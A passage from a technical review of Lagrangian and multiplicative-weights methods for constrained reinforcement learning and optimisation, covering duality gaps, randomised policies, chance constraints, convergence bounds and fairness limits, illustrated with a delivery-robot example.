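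The fixed-multiplier results are probably the most informative. A fixed multiplier cannot oscillate, yet training with one still missed the limit in seven settings. This was partly because the researchers had to estimate the right value from smoothed curves, but the runs also varied widely. In HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the average cost was 284 and the standard deviation across the ten runs was 428. Similarly, in the robot example with a multiplier of 0.75, the average cost could be exactly 4 without any single run being near 4.

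The two adaptive rules also produced large differences between runs. A method whose average cost is within the limit can therefore still produce individual policies that break it, and Spoor and colleagues ask whether teams should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. In the steep part of a curve, a stricter limit would greatly reduce return.

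## When can no penalty recover the best constrained policy?

Even a steady multiplier may never lead to the best policy. If the delivery-robot team cannot mix policies, Medium is the best choice under a cost limit of 4, but no multiplier makes training return it.

### Everett's gaps

Everett described this problem in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). The method relies on a result that holds whatever the shape of the reward or the cost. If a policy has the highest penalised reward at some multiplier, no policy with the same cost or less has a higher reward, because such a policy would also have a higher penalised reward.

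Training with any multiplier therefore finds the best policy for some cost limit, though perhaps not the limit the team wants. Below 0.75, training returns Fast, the best policy for a limit of 8. Above 0.75, it returns Slow, the best policy for a limit of 0. No multiplier produces a policy with a cost strictly between 0 and 8, a range Everett called a gap. If Medium earned 7.5 instead of 6, it would have the highest penalised reward at every multiplier between 0.625 and 0.875, and training could find it.

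Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution. A 1965 reply, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, objected that for some simple problems, each penalised version is easy to solve but there is no apparent way to combine the answers into even a reasonable approximation. The robot team has the same difficulty because Fast breaks the limit, Slow earns only 4, and the team can't combine them without mixing.

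### What the relaxation solves instead

Everett left open how to choose several multipliers at once. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, proposed taking them from a linear programme over the solutions found so far, and pointed out that this is column generation. The programme gives each solution a weight, which they interpreted as the probability of using it. They added that if randomising is acceptable, the planner should have allowed it in the original problem.

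Under Geoffrion's theorem of 1974, the best bound from Lagrangian relaxation equals the best value among points in the convex hull of the candidate solutions that satisfy the relaxed constraints. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the candidates. According to *Geoffrion’s Theorem Beyond Finiteness and Rationality* (Dey, Meunier and Morán, 2025), the theorem requires that the original problem have a solution and that the candidates be either finite in number or the whole-number points of a region described by finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients.

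A decision process with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so the theorem applies. The duality gap is then exactly the reward the team loses by not mixing policies, here 7 − 6 = 1. The theorem also covers neural networks in principle, because a computer stores each weight with limited precision, so the weights have finitely many possible settings. If training found the best weights at every multiplier, the minimum of the dual function would equal the reward of the best mixture of networks. Lasserre (2001), in *Duality and randomization in nonlinear programming*, explains the gap in general nonlinear problems the same way.

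A counterexample from Dey and colleagues shows why the conditions matter. In essence, it maximises x over non-negative whole numbers x and y with y = √2x. The only solution is x = y = 0, since √2 is irrational. They keep the constraint y ≤ √2x and replace y ≥ √2x with a penalty for violating it. However large x is, some whole number y falls short of √2x by at most 1, so no finite penalty weight stops x from growing, and the bound is infinite. Yet every weighted average of the whole-number points satisfying y ≤ √2x that lies on the line y = √2x has x = 0. The Slater condition rules out such cases.

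When policies cannot be mixed, it can help to consider those that nearly tie for the highest penalised reward. Brooks and Geoffrion describe how to recover them from the final multipliers. At a multiplier of 0.75, Medium's penalised value is 6, while Fast and Slow both have 7. A team that evaluates every saved policy whose penalised value is within 1 of the highest would find Medium. The team would not know in advance what margin to use, but if there is one limit and the multiplier is optimal, the dual bound minus the reward of the best feasible policy found so far is always a large enough margin.

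### A penalty that always ends at an extreme

The gap doesn't depend on having only three policies. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with a continuous range of solutions:

> minimise cos x
>
> subject to sin x ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x ≤ π/2

When ε = 0.6, the solution is the largest permitted value, x = arcsin 0.6 ≈ 0.64, because the cosine falls as x grows. The cosine there is 0.8. A fixed penalty with coefficient c replaces this problem with minimising cos x + c sin x. That function is concave on the whole interval, so its minimum is at an endpoint. For c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and exceeds the limit. For c above 1, it is at 0, where the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1. At c = 1, both endpoints are minima.

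The Lagrange multiplier at the true solution is ε/√(1 − ε²) = 0.75. With c = 0.75, the penalised objective is 1 at x = 0, 0.75 at x = π/2 and 1.25 at the true solution, which is its maximum on the interval. Gradient descent that starts right next to the true solution therefore moves away from it.

As with the robot, a mixture does better than the best single point, which the penalty cannot reach. Choosing π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise gives an average sine of 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.4, half the cosine at the best single point. The best dual bound is also 0.4, as Geoffrion's theorem suggests.

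Adapting the multiplier is not enough to reach the best single point. Ramirez and colleagues note that the plain gradient update does not converge on this problem. An update rule with proportional and integral terms and enough damping reached the best point, arcsin ε, at every limit they tested. They describe this rule as equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic penalty can make the objective curve upwards around the solution.

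Penalising only violations works too. In the robot example, suppose the team subtracts ρ from a policy's score for each unit of expected cost above 4 and adds nothing for staying below. Fast then scores 10 − 4ρ, Medium 6 and Slow 4, so any ρ above 1 makes Medium the best. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. However, this penalty depends on the policy's total expected cost, so a team cannot simply subtract it from the reward at each step.

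### Constraints or fixed penalties?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. Besides the gap, they object to the work of tuning. Developers can set a limit directly from the result they want, but a coefficient only sets how heavily violations are weighted against the objective, and its effect is hard to predict. In one example, at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero. Finding a suitable coefficient by bisection took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one.

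Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude, then used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier. The 14 smallest coefficients left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. With the multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes hit the target, and accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest coefficient that met the limit. They concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a coefficient that works, so the test shows that the coefficient is hard to tune but does not show that a gap exists.

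Their remaining argument is about accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient looks like ordinary tuning, even if it lets a language model give a few more unsafe answers in return for being more helpful, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can question. This seems right for any requirement that an outsider has to check, and it would hold even if the penalty could reach every solution.

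Ramirez and colleagues list several drawbacks of constrained training. The multipliers may oscillate, damping the oscillation adds settings to tune, and a limit that holds on the training data may fail on new data. They regard the last problem as no worse than it is with penalties. The extra computation is small, about 5% per run in one test and 2% in another.

Penalties are the better choice when a quantity is a soft preference, a regulariser or a proxy without a meaningful threshold, because a hard limit would impose a cutoff that the problem doesn't have. They are also better when the developer knows the price. When the robot team paid an insurer 0.5 units of reward per unit of the limit, the team wanted to maximise the penalised reward at λ = 0.5. This is 6 for Fast and 4 for the other two policies, so training at this fixed multiplier finds the right policy without a master problem.

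### Why randomised policies close the gap

The zero-gap theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* covers both finite and continuous sets of states and actions. It requires that rewards are bounded, that the Slater condition holds, and that the policy can use any probability distribution over actions in each state.

The proof depends on the fact that averaging the occupancy measures of two policies gives the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose reward and costs are the averages of the first two policies' rewards and costs.

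The argument fails if the team cannot use the averaged policy. The theorem does not cover DDPG or TD3, which appeared in the disturbance rejection tests, because they train deterministic policies.

The zero-gap guarantee also fails if reward and cost are not linear in the same occupancy measure. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies policies that must meet a limit under the worst of several possible transition models. In its example, the gap is positive because the worst model for the reward differs from the worst model for the constraint, and the gap disappears when the two coincide. A team that wants a safety limit to hold despite an uncertain simulator therefore cannot rely on the zero-gap guarantee.

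Another difficulty arises when several agents have their own rewards, because there is no single objective to penalise. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, Das, Paternain and colleagues (2025) note that strong duality fails even in potential games, where one common function measures every agent's gain from changing its own policy.

### The gap for neural policies

A neural network can only approximate most policies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* calls a class of networks ε-universal if, for every policy, some setting of the weights gives action probabilities that differ from the policy's by at most ε in total in every state. These differences accumulate because a different action leads to different later states, but the paper shows that the normalised occupancy measures of the policy and its approximation, which each add up to 1, differ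 by at most ε/(1 − γ).

To turn this into a bound, measure reward and cost as discounted averages per step. Let B₀ be the largest absolute reward in a step and B the largest absolute cost. Let Λ be the sum of the optimal multipliers after every limit has become tighter by Bε/(1 − γ). The lowest value of the dual function for networks is then at most

> (B₀ + ΛB) ε/(1 − γ)

below the true optimum. The reasoning is to start from the best policy for the tighter limits and approximate it with a network. The slack absorbs the error in the costs, so the network meets the original limits. Tightening the limits costs at most ΛBε/(1 − γ) in reward, and the approximation costs at most B₀ε/(1 − γ). The best single network is therefore also within this distance of the optimum, and the duality gap for networks can't be larger. The paper states the formula for discounted totals, but there the same argument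 gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The paper concludes that using a network loses "almost" nothing, but the bound supports this only for very accurate networks. Suppose rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, Λ is 0.75 and γ is 0.99. With ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.175 per step. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.75, above the highest possible reward. If the tighter limits are impossible to meet, Λ is infinite and the bound gives no information.

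The paper also points out that most networks used in practice are not universal in this sense, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A robot with such a policy could not choose between 2 and 10 km/h with equal probability without sometimes choosing speeds in between.

The paper tests the theory on a grid where an agent must reach a goal over one of two bridges. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent has to avoid with 99% probability. With an exact shortest-path algorithm as the best-response oracle, the measured gap fell to practically zero. With one policy-gradient step per round, it fell more slowly. Grouping neighbouring cells, so that the policy had to treat them alike, increased the gap. With the coarsest grouping, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

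### The right multipliers and the wrong policy

Even without a duality gap, training at the optimal multipliers may return a policy that breaks the limits, as Fast does at 0.75. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that every optimal policy of the constrained problem is also optimal for the penalised one, but the reverse need not hold.

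In their example, an agent monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base R₀. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

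Penalised training gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every chance and spends half its time there, so the two regions share only the other half. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the best policy stays in that region forever. The correct multipliers are both 1, but then every step earns the same reward and all policies are optimal, so the multipliers do not determine which policy to follow.

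This is a more extreme version of the tie between Fast and Slow. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common, because they occur whenever the constrained problem requires a randomised policy.

### Giving the policy the multiplier as an input

One remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after training. During training, the policy receives the multipliers as part of the state and learns the best behaviour for a range of them. During deployment, the network's weights stay fixed while the agent acts for a short period, measures how far it fell short of each requirement, updates the multipliers and continues.

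In the robot example, such a policy would behave like Fast when the penalty is below 0.75 and like Slow when it is above. Updating the penalty after each episode with a step size of 0.1 makes the robot go through the same cycle of Fast and Slow that spoiled the subgradient method, but here the cycling is intended. The robot's average cost approaches 4 and its average reward approaches 7.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1. The expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size and B bounds how far one step's cost can be from its limit. For the robot, if each episode counts as one step, the expected average reward can fall short of the optimum by at most 0.8. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's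 true values, and that the policy is the best response to every multiplier it receives.

The multiplier works as a memory of past shortfalls. In the monitoring problem, a deterministic agent could also succeed by remembering where it had been and repeating the sequence base, R₁ twice, base, R₂ twice. The multipliers produce similar switching without anyone designing the schedule. In a simulation with 1,000 periods of ten steps, the agent's behaviour in R₁ jumped between always leaving and always staying. Neither behaviour solves the problem on its own, but on average the agent spent exactly one third of its time in R₁.

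Ordinary primal-dual training, which updates the policy and multipliers together, switched in the same way but much later. After λ₁ passed 1, it took about 8,000 more periods to relearn the policy. The times are not directly comparable because the step sizes were much smaller than in the first simulation, but only a policy already trained to respond to each multiplier can switch at once.

In a larger test, the agent moved in a continuous square and had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the four requirements. The main reward was zero everywhere, so the test doesn't measure how much reward the method gives up.

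The guarantee suits limits on accumulated quantities such as energy use or wear. It protects much less against serious accidents, because any single period can exceed the limit as long as later ones compensate. The agent also has to measure its costs during deployment, which may be difficult if the harm appears only later. Das and colleagues extend the scheme to several agents and again prove that long-run costs stay within their limits with probability 1.

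### Limits that must hold in every episode

Some limits are not about averages at all. Jeremy McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes three kinds, where C is the total cost of an episode and L the limit. (This is not the McMahan who developed the double-oracle method.)

| Limit | Requirement | Best choice for the robot with L = 4 | Reward | Average cost |
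|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The average of C is at most L | Fast and Slow, half each | 7 | 4 |
| Chance | C exceeds L with probability at most δ | Fast 10%, Medium 90% (δ = 0.1) | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Almost sure | C never exceeds L | Medium | 6 | 4 |

The table assumes that every episode of a policy has exactly that policy's expected cost. Under the almost-sure limit, the best policy is Medium, which no multiplier on the average cost can select. The chance limit allows a higher average cost than the expectation limit does, so neither of these two limits implies the other.

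Multipliers still work if the penalty is the same for every episode that exceeds the limit, however large the excess. With a fixed penalty of μ, Fast scores 10 − μ, so Medium is best for any μ above 4. In a sequential problem, the state must also include the agent's running total of costs. A chance limit then becomes an ordinary expectation limit in a larger decision process, and the zero-gap theorem applies again if some policy exceeds the limit with probability below δ. For an almost-sure limit, δ is zero. No policy can exceed the limit with probability below zero, so the Slater condition fails.

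This is difficult because the running total can take an enormous number of values. Linear programming finds the best randomised policy under expectation limits in polynomial time, but the problem is NP-hard for the other two kinds of limit. Jeremy McMahan's algorithm therefore allows a small violation. It runs in polynomial time and either reports that no policy meets the limits or returns one that earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds each limit by at most ε. For a chance limit, the policy may exceed both L and δ by this amount. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid the violation altogether.

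The algorithm gives the agent a budget for the rest of the episode. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget for every state that might come next. If the limit is on expected cost, the action's immediate cost plus the average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget. If the budget is 4, the action costs 1 and two states are equally likely to follow, the new budgets can be 3 and 3, or 6 and 0. Finding the best division is as hard as the knapsack problem, so the algorithm handles one next state at a time and rounds the partial sums up to a grid.

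These are the first polynomial-time approximations for chance limits, for deterministic policies under several expectation limits, and for combinations of different kinds of limit. The running time grows exponentially with the number of limits, and the guarantee of no lost reward requires finitely many states. A neural policy can still have a budget in its state, as in *Saute RL*, which gives the policy its remaining safety budget as an input.

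### Limits shared by many components

The strength of a relaxation also depends on what its multipliers average over. *Integer programming for weakly coupled stochastic dynamic programs with partial information* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2020) studies systems whose components evolve independently but share resources in every period. For example, an airline has to decide which parts of a plane to service in each maintenance slot, using noisy sensor readings and a fixed number of technicians. Walraven and Spaan's bridge maintenance problem, in which the bridges share a budget, was easier because only the expected total had to stay within the limit.

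Consider two machines and a technician who can repair one of them per day. Each machine has a fault with probability 0.8 on the first day and 0.2 on the second. A repair earns 10, and faults do not carry over.

| What the limit applies to | Multipliers | Upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected repairs over both days, at most 2 | One | 20 |
| Expected repairs on each day, at most 1 | One per day | 14 |
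| Repairs on each day, for every combination of faults, at most 1 | One per day and combination | 13.2 |

The last row is the true optimum, since at least one machine has a fault with probability 0.96 on the first day and 0.36 on the second. More multipliers give a tighter bound, but the number of combinations doubles with each added machine. A multiplier that depends on the combination also links the machines again, so they can no longer be solved as separate subproblems.

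The middle relaxation often becomes more accurate as systems grow. With two machines, one technician and fault probabilities of one half, it allows an average of one repair per day, when only 0.75 are possible. With 100 machines and 50 technicians, it allows 50 and about 48 are possible, because the number of faults is rarely far from its average.

Geoffrion's theorem also implies that the Lagrangian bound is never looser than the bound from the plain linear programme, if both relaxations keep the same shared limits. This is because the convex hull of the whole-number solutions lies inside the region that remains after dropping the whole-number requirement. The Lagrangian bound takes more work to compute because it requires solving each component's problem exactly.

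Cohen and Parmentier use column generation to compute a Lagrangian bound on memoryless policies, which choose each action from the current observation alone. They use an extended linear programme to compute a bound that also covers policies with memory. For a single component, the plain linear relaxation is equivalent to assuming that the decision maker can see the true state. Extra inequalities tighten the relaxation by accounting for how little the observations reveal.

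They used these bounds to show that their policies were within 10% of the optimum for systems of 20 components with five states each. Earlier work had handled about ten components with two states each.

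## What do multiplicative weights guarantee, and how slowly?

In the subgradient example, training alternated between Slow and Fast forever, but an equal mixture of the two was optimal. The multiplicative-weights method returns such a mixture by design. It also guarantees, in advance, a limit on the number of rounds needed to get within a chosen distance of the optimum, though that limit is often far more rounds than any team could run.

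### The update and its regret

*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) introduces the idea with an investor who hears predictions from n forecasters each morning. The investor gives every forecaster a weight, follows the weighted majority and reduces the weight of anyone who was wrong. In a constrained problem, each constraint takes the place of a forecaster and gains weight when the current solution breaks it.

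Let vᵢ be the violation of constraint i in the current round, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with negative values for slack. All weights start at 1. After each round, the coordinator updates them with a step size η of at most 1:

> wᵢ ← wᵢ × exp(ηvᵢ)

Arora and colleagues mostly multiply by 1 + ηvᵢ instead, which is nearly the same for small steps. Constraint i's share of the total weight is pᵢ. The regret is the most violated constraint's total violation over all rounds, minus the weighted violation Σ pᵢvᵢ summed over the same rounds. If the regret is small, the weights captured nearly as much violation as they would have if all the weight had been on that constraint in every round.

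The proof that the regret stays small follows the sum of the weights, which starts at n. Since eˣ is at most 1 + x + x² for x between −1 and 1, one round multiplies the sum by at most 1 + ηΣpᵢvᵢ + η², which is at most exp(ηΣpᵢvᵢ + η²). After T rounds, the sum is therefore at most

> n × exp(η × total weighted violation + η²T)

The weight of constraint i is exp(η × total violation of i), and one weight cannot exceed the sum of all of them. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

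> total violation of i − total weighted violation ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT

With η = √(ln n / T), the right side is 2√(T ln n), so the average regret per round falls towards zero as 1/√T. The bound holds for any sequence of violations, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the weights.

Increasing the step size shrinks one term and enlarges the other. A constraint that starts with 1/n of the weight has to grow by a factor of about n before it dominates, which takes about (ln n)/η rounds. A larger step shortens this delay but makes the weights change too much in response to each new policy.

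### From low regret to a nearly optimal mixture

To turn shares into multipliers, the coordinator needs a cap B on their sum, and sets λᵢ = Bpᵢ. It also keeps one spare weight, for a constraint whose violation is always zero, so that the real multipliers can add up to less than B. Let ρ be the largest amount by which any policy can break a limit or stay below it, in the original units. This is the width of the problem. In these units, the average regret is at most

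> δ = 2Bρ√(ln n / T)

Suppose training returns the best policy for the current multipliers in every round. Its penalised value is then the dual function, which is never below the constrained optimum R*. The average over all rounds is therefore at least R* as well. By the regret bound, replacing the changing multipliers with any fixed λ within the cap lowers this average by at most δ. The equal mixture of all T policies has their average reward and average violations Vᵢ, so for every such λ

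> R(mixture) − Σ λᵢVᵢ(mixture) ≥ R* − δ

Setting λ to zero shows that the mixture's reward is within δ of the optimum. To bound the worst violation V, put the whole cap on that constraint. This gives BV ≤ R(mixture) − R* + δ. Breaking every limit by at most V can raise the reward by at most Λ*V, where Λ* is the sum of the optimal multipliers. Therefore

> V ≤ δ / (B − Λ*)

The cap must be larger than Λ*. If the robot team capped the multiplier at 0.5, training would return Fast in every round, and the mixture would never meet the limit. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) uses the same argument with a separate cap on each multiplier, again above its optimal value.

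The mixture and the average of the multipliers form an approximate saddle point, meaning that no other policy improves the penalised value at the average multipliers by more than δ, and no other multipliers within the cap lower the mixture's penalised value by more than δ. The dual function at the average multipliers gives an upper bound on the optimum, so the team can stop early if the two bounds meet sooner than the formula requires.

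### The robot example

Suppose λ is capped at 2 and the algorithm multiplies the cost limit's weight by exp(0.1 × violation) after each round. The limit's weight and the spare weight are equal at first, so λ starts at half the cap, or 1.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Average cost so far | Average reward so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Slow | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.80 | Slow | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.62 | Fast | 2.67 | 6 |
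| 4 | 0.80 | Slow | 2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.62 | Fast | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.80 | Slow | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 0.80 | Slow | 3.92 | 6.94 |

From the second round on, Slow and Fast alternate. The average approaches a cost of 4 and a reward of 7, a combination neither policy achieves alone. The logarithm of the limit's weight is 0.1 times the total violation so far. Since the weight settles into a narrow range, the total violation stays between −8 and −4, so the average violation approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

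The average multiplier does less well. It settles near 0.71, where the dual function is 7.15, because the step never shrinks. A smaller step would bring it closer to 0.75.

The average reward is within 0.1 of the optimum after about 60 rounds. The general bound assumes a much smaller step and guarantees the same accuracy after about 18,000 rounds. Column generation needed two training runs, including the final check.

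### From prediction to linear programming

The update came from work on prediction. In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1996), Yoav Freund (not the Freund of the duality notes) and Schapire took Littlestone and Warmuth's rule for combining forecasters and adapted it to a much wider class of decisions. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), they used it to play a zero-sum game repeatedly. If one player updates multiplicatively and the other always gives the best response, the averages of their strategies approach optimal play. This gives a short proof of von Neumann's theorem that the value of such a game does not depend on which player commits first.

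AdaBoost also comes from this work. It is related to LPBoost much as multiplicative weights are to column generation.

By 1979, operations researchers had Lagrangian methods that converged in the limit, but Shapiro wrote that year that progress took "the correct combination of artistic expertise and luck". Plotkin, Shmoys and Tardos (1995), in *Fast Approximation Algorithms for Fractional Packing and Covering Problems*, proved a bound on the running time of one such method. Their method extends earlier work on sending several kinds of traffic through a network with limited capacity. Arora and colleagues later showed that this method, AdaBoost and many others are versions of one algorithm and have nearly the same proof.

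### Why width is expensive

Solving the formula for δ gives the number of rounds:

> T = 4B²ρ² ln n / δ²

Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of training runs, and so does doubling the width. Adding constraints has a smaller effect, since going from 10 weights to 1,000 only triples the number of rounds. With ordinary gradient steps, the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of constraints, so the number of rounds grows in direct proportion to the number of constraints.

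A rare but severe harm makes the width large. Suppose ten kinds of accident each have a cost between 0 and 100 per episode and a limit of 1. A policy can exceed a limit by as much as 99 but can stay below it by at most 1. Arora and colleagues use this asymmetry to replace ρ², which is 9,801 here, with the product of the two numbers, which is 99. This refinement requires the update with the factor 1 + ηvᵢ. By their formula, meeting all ten limits to within 0.1 then takes about 180,000 rounds instead of 18 million. That many rounds may be acceptable when each is a shortest-path computation, but not when each is a training run.

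A better coordinator cannot always avoid this slow convergence. Klein and Young's *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* studies methods that learn about the easy constraints only by calling an exact linear optimiser. These include column generation, Benders decomposition and Held and Karp's method. On some problems with m constraints, every such method needs on the order of ρ log(m)/ε² calls, where ρ and ε are measured relative to the limits. The proof uses random games in which any nearly optimal mixture must contain about that many strategies, while each call supplies only one.

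This lower bound never exceeds roughly the square root of m, so it rules out almost nothing when there are ten safety limits. Column generation may then need little more than ten runs, but it is guaranteed only to finish eventually, with no worst-case rate like the one above.

In the number-naming game, with about a million numbers to choose from and payoffs of at most 2, multiplicative weights come within 0.1 of optimal play in about 22,000 rounds. The related double-oracle method typically needs hundreds of thousands. However, multiplicative weights require storing a weight for every number, including those that neither player would ever use.

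A team can combine the two methods by choosing multipliers with multiplicative weights and then solving a linear programme for the best mixture of the stored policies. If the programme allows the same small violation, its mixture is at least as good as the equal mixture, so the guarantee still holds. In the robot example, the best mixture of the stored policies after round 3 earns a reward of 7, while the equal mixture earns 6.

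### Learning from recorded behaviour

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, train policies on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. In each round, fitted Q iteration, which estimates future costs by repeated regression, finds a policy for the current multipliers. Because the new policy cannot be tested, a similar regression estimates its objective and constraint costs. The coordinator then updates the multipliers by exponentiated gradient, the rule that Agarwal and colleagues also use for fair classifiers. A second training run, at the average multipliers, gives one of two bounds, and the method stops once the gap between them is at most ω.

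With m limits and constraint costs of at most G, Le and colleagues prove that this takes at most 16B²G² ln(m + 1)/ω² rounds. (The update printed in the paper lowers the multiplier of a violated limit, which looks like a sign error.)

In their first test, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid and must keep its probability of falling into a hole at or below 0.1. The data are 5,000 episodes from a deliberately poor policy that exceeded this limit. The learned mixtures always met the limit, and they reached the goal nearly as often as a policy trained online without it.

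Le and colleagues write that the fast convergence supports their theory, but their settings were far from those in the theorem. With their cap of 30, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would require about a million rounds with a step of about 0.0008, and they used a step of 50. The test therefore shows that the method can work well with large steps, which the theorem does not cover.

In the second, harder test, a policy drives a simulated racing car using only camera images, choosing among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. The training data are about 1,500 drives, or 94,000 recorded transitions. Two constraints limit braking and distance from the centre of the lane to about 75% of an unconstrained policy's levels. The mixture broke the braking limit in the first few rounds, then met both limits while driving about as well as the unconstrained policy.

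For comparison, Le and colleagues searched a grid of fixed multipliers. Only about 10% of the resulting policies met both limits, and one of the two learning algorithms produced none that did. Unlike Slow and Fast, the individual policies in the mixture nearly always met the limits on their own, so a team could deploy just one of them, although the guarantee covers only the mixture.

### Aiming for a target set

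Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, use a convex set of acceptable outcomes instead of a list of limits. Each policy has a vector of expected measurements, such as distance travelled and probability of a crash, and the vector z for a mixture of policies must lie in this set. The distance from z to the set is the largest value of λ · z over a suitable set of multipliers λ, so finding the mixture closest to the set is a zero-sum game. Their algorithm, ApproPO, updates the multipliers with gradient steps instead of multiplicative ones, but the saddle-point argument is the same.

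After T rounds, the distance exceeds the smallest possible one by at most

> (B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁

Here B bounds the size of the measurements in one step, ε₀ is how far each trained policy falls short of the best response, and ε₁ is the error in estimating its measurements. More rounds reduce only the first term. With γ = 0.99 and B = 1, reducing that term to 0.1 takes about a million rounds.

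Two shortcuts make the algorithm practical. If a mixture in the target set exists, then for any multipliers some policy has a penalised reward of at least zero. Training can therefore stop once it reaches roughly that level, without finding the best policy. ApproPO also stores every policy with its measurements. When the multipliers change, a dot product gives each stored policy's new penalised reward. If one is good enough, the algorithm reuses it. Otherwise, it starts training from the best one. To maximise a reward, a team can binary search over reward targets, running the algorithm for each and reusing the stored policies.

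The stored policies are columns in all but name, though ApproPO never solves a master problem to choose their weights.

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small grid where a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The crash probability could be at most 0.2 and the reward had to be at least −0.17. Over 25 runs, ApproPO met the safety limit and reached a reward similar to that of *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, both after about 8,000 steps in the environment. The comparison somewhat favors ApproPO, because the researchers based its reward target on the other method's result.

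ApproPO could also meet a requirement that the other method cannot express. The rover's visits had to be spread over part of the grid, within a distance of 0.12 from a uniform distribution. This requirement raised the number of multipliers from 2 to 66, still far fewer than the 8,704 parameters in each policy network.

### Work since 2025

Because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, a huge number of constraints adds few rounds, but the coordinator must still store and update a weight for each one. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as sex or high income, people fall into about a million overlapping groups. The logarithm of a million is about 14, but a coordinator with one weight per group would have to update a million weights each round. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues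 (2025) avoid listing every group by using an optimisation routine that searches for the group a policy serves worst. Their guarantees cover small decision processes with any groups, and large ones if the groups have a suitable structure, as combinations of attributes do. A simpler algorithm works for arbitrary groups and had low average violations in their experiments, but its convergence proof gives no polynomial time bound.

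Eaton and colleagues also replace each violation with its positive part, so that slack in one policy no longer offsets violations by another in the mixture. For the robot, this rules out any use of Fast and leaves Medium as the best choice. As with any penalty on violations alone, ordinary training cannot find the best response directly.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to long-run averages when the transition probabilities must be estimated from samples. Its algorithm caps the multiplier and rounds it to a grid after every update, so training uses only a finite set of penalised rewards.

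Changing the subproblem can also improve the rate. Klein and Young note that methods with nonlinear subproblems can beat their lower bound, and some need rounds proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot solve such a subproblem directly, because its objective is linear in the occupancy measure. But language-model training often adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which makes the objective nonlinear.

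*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses this penalty in training from human preferences. With this penalty, the best response to any multipliers is a single policy, which weights each answer by its reference probability times exp(penalised reward / temperature). Suppose Fast, Slow and Medium are equally likely under the reference policy and the temperature is 1. At λ = 0.75, the policy chooses Fast and Slow 42% of the time each and Medium 16%. Its expected cost is exactly 4, so the team doesn't need a mixture of stored policies. The reward is 6.84 instead of 7, because the policy still sometimes chooses Medium. A lower temperature reduces this loss but brings back the kink in the dual function.

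In the paper's experiment, a policy chooses between two candidate answers to maximise a learned safety score, subject to a minimum average helpfulness. On 74,000 training examples, the reference policy missed the minimum by 0.24 and the constrained policy by 0.0006. The constrained policy met the minimum on 7,000 test examples. The safety score on the training examples rose from −1.90 to −1.60.

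## How well do these methods make classifiers fair?

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues applied multiplicative weights to fairness limits. Each round trains an ordinary classifier on reweighted data, and the result is an equal mixture of all the classifiers. The method matched or beat existing alternatives. Researchers have since extended it to handle too many groups to list, but they have also found that classifiers often meet their fairness limits in training and then violate them on new data.

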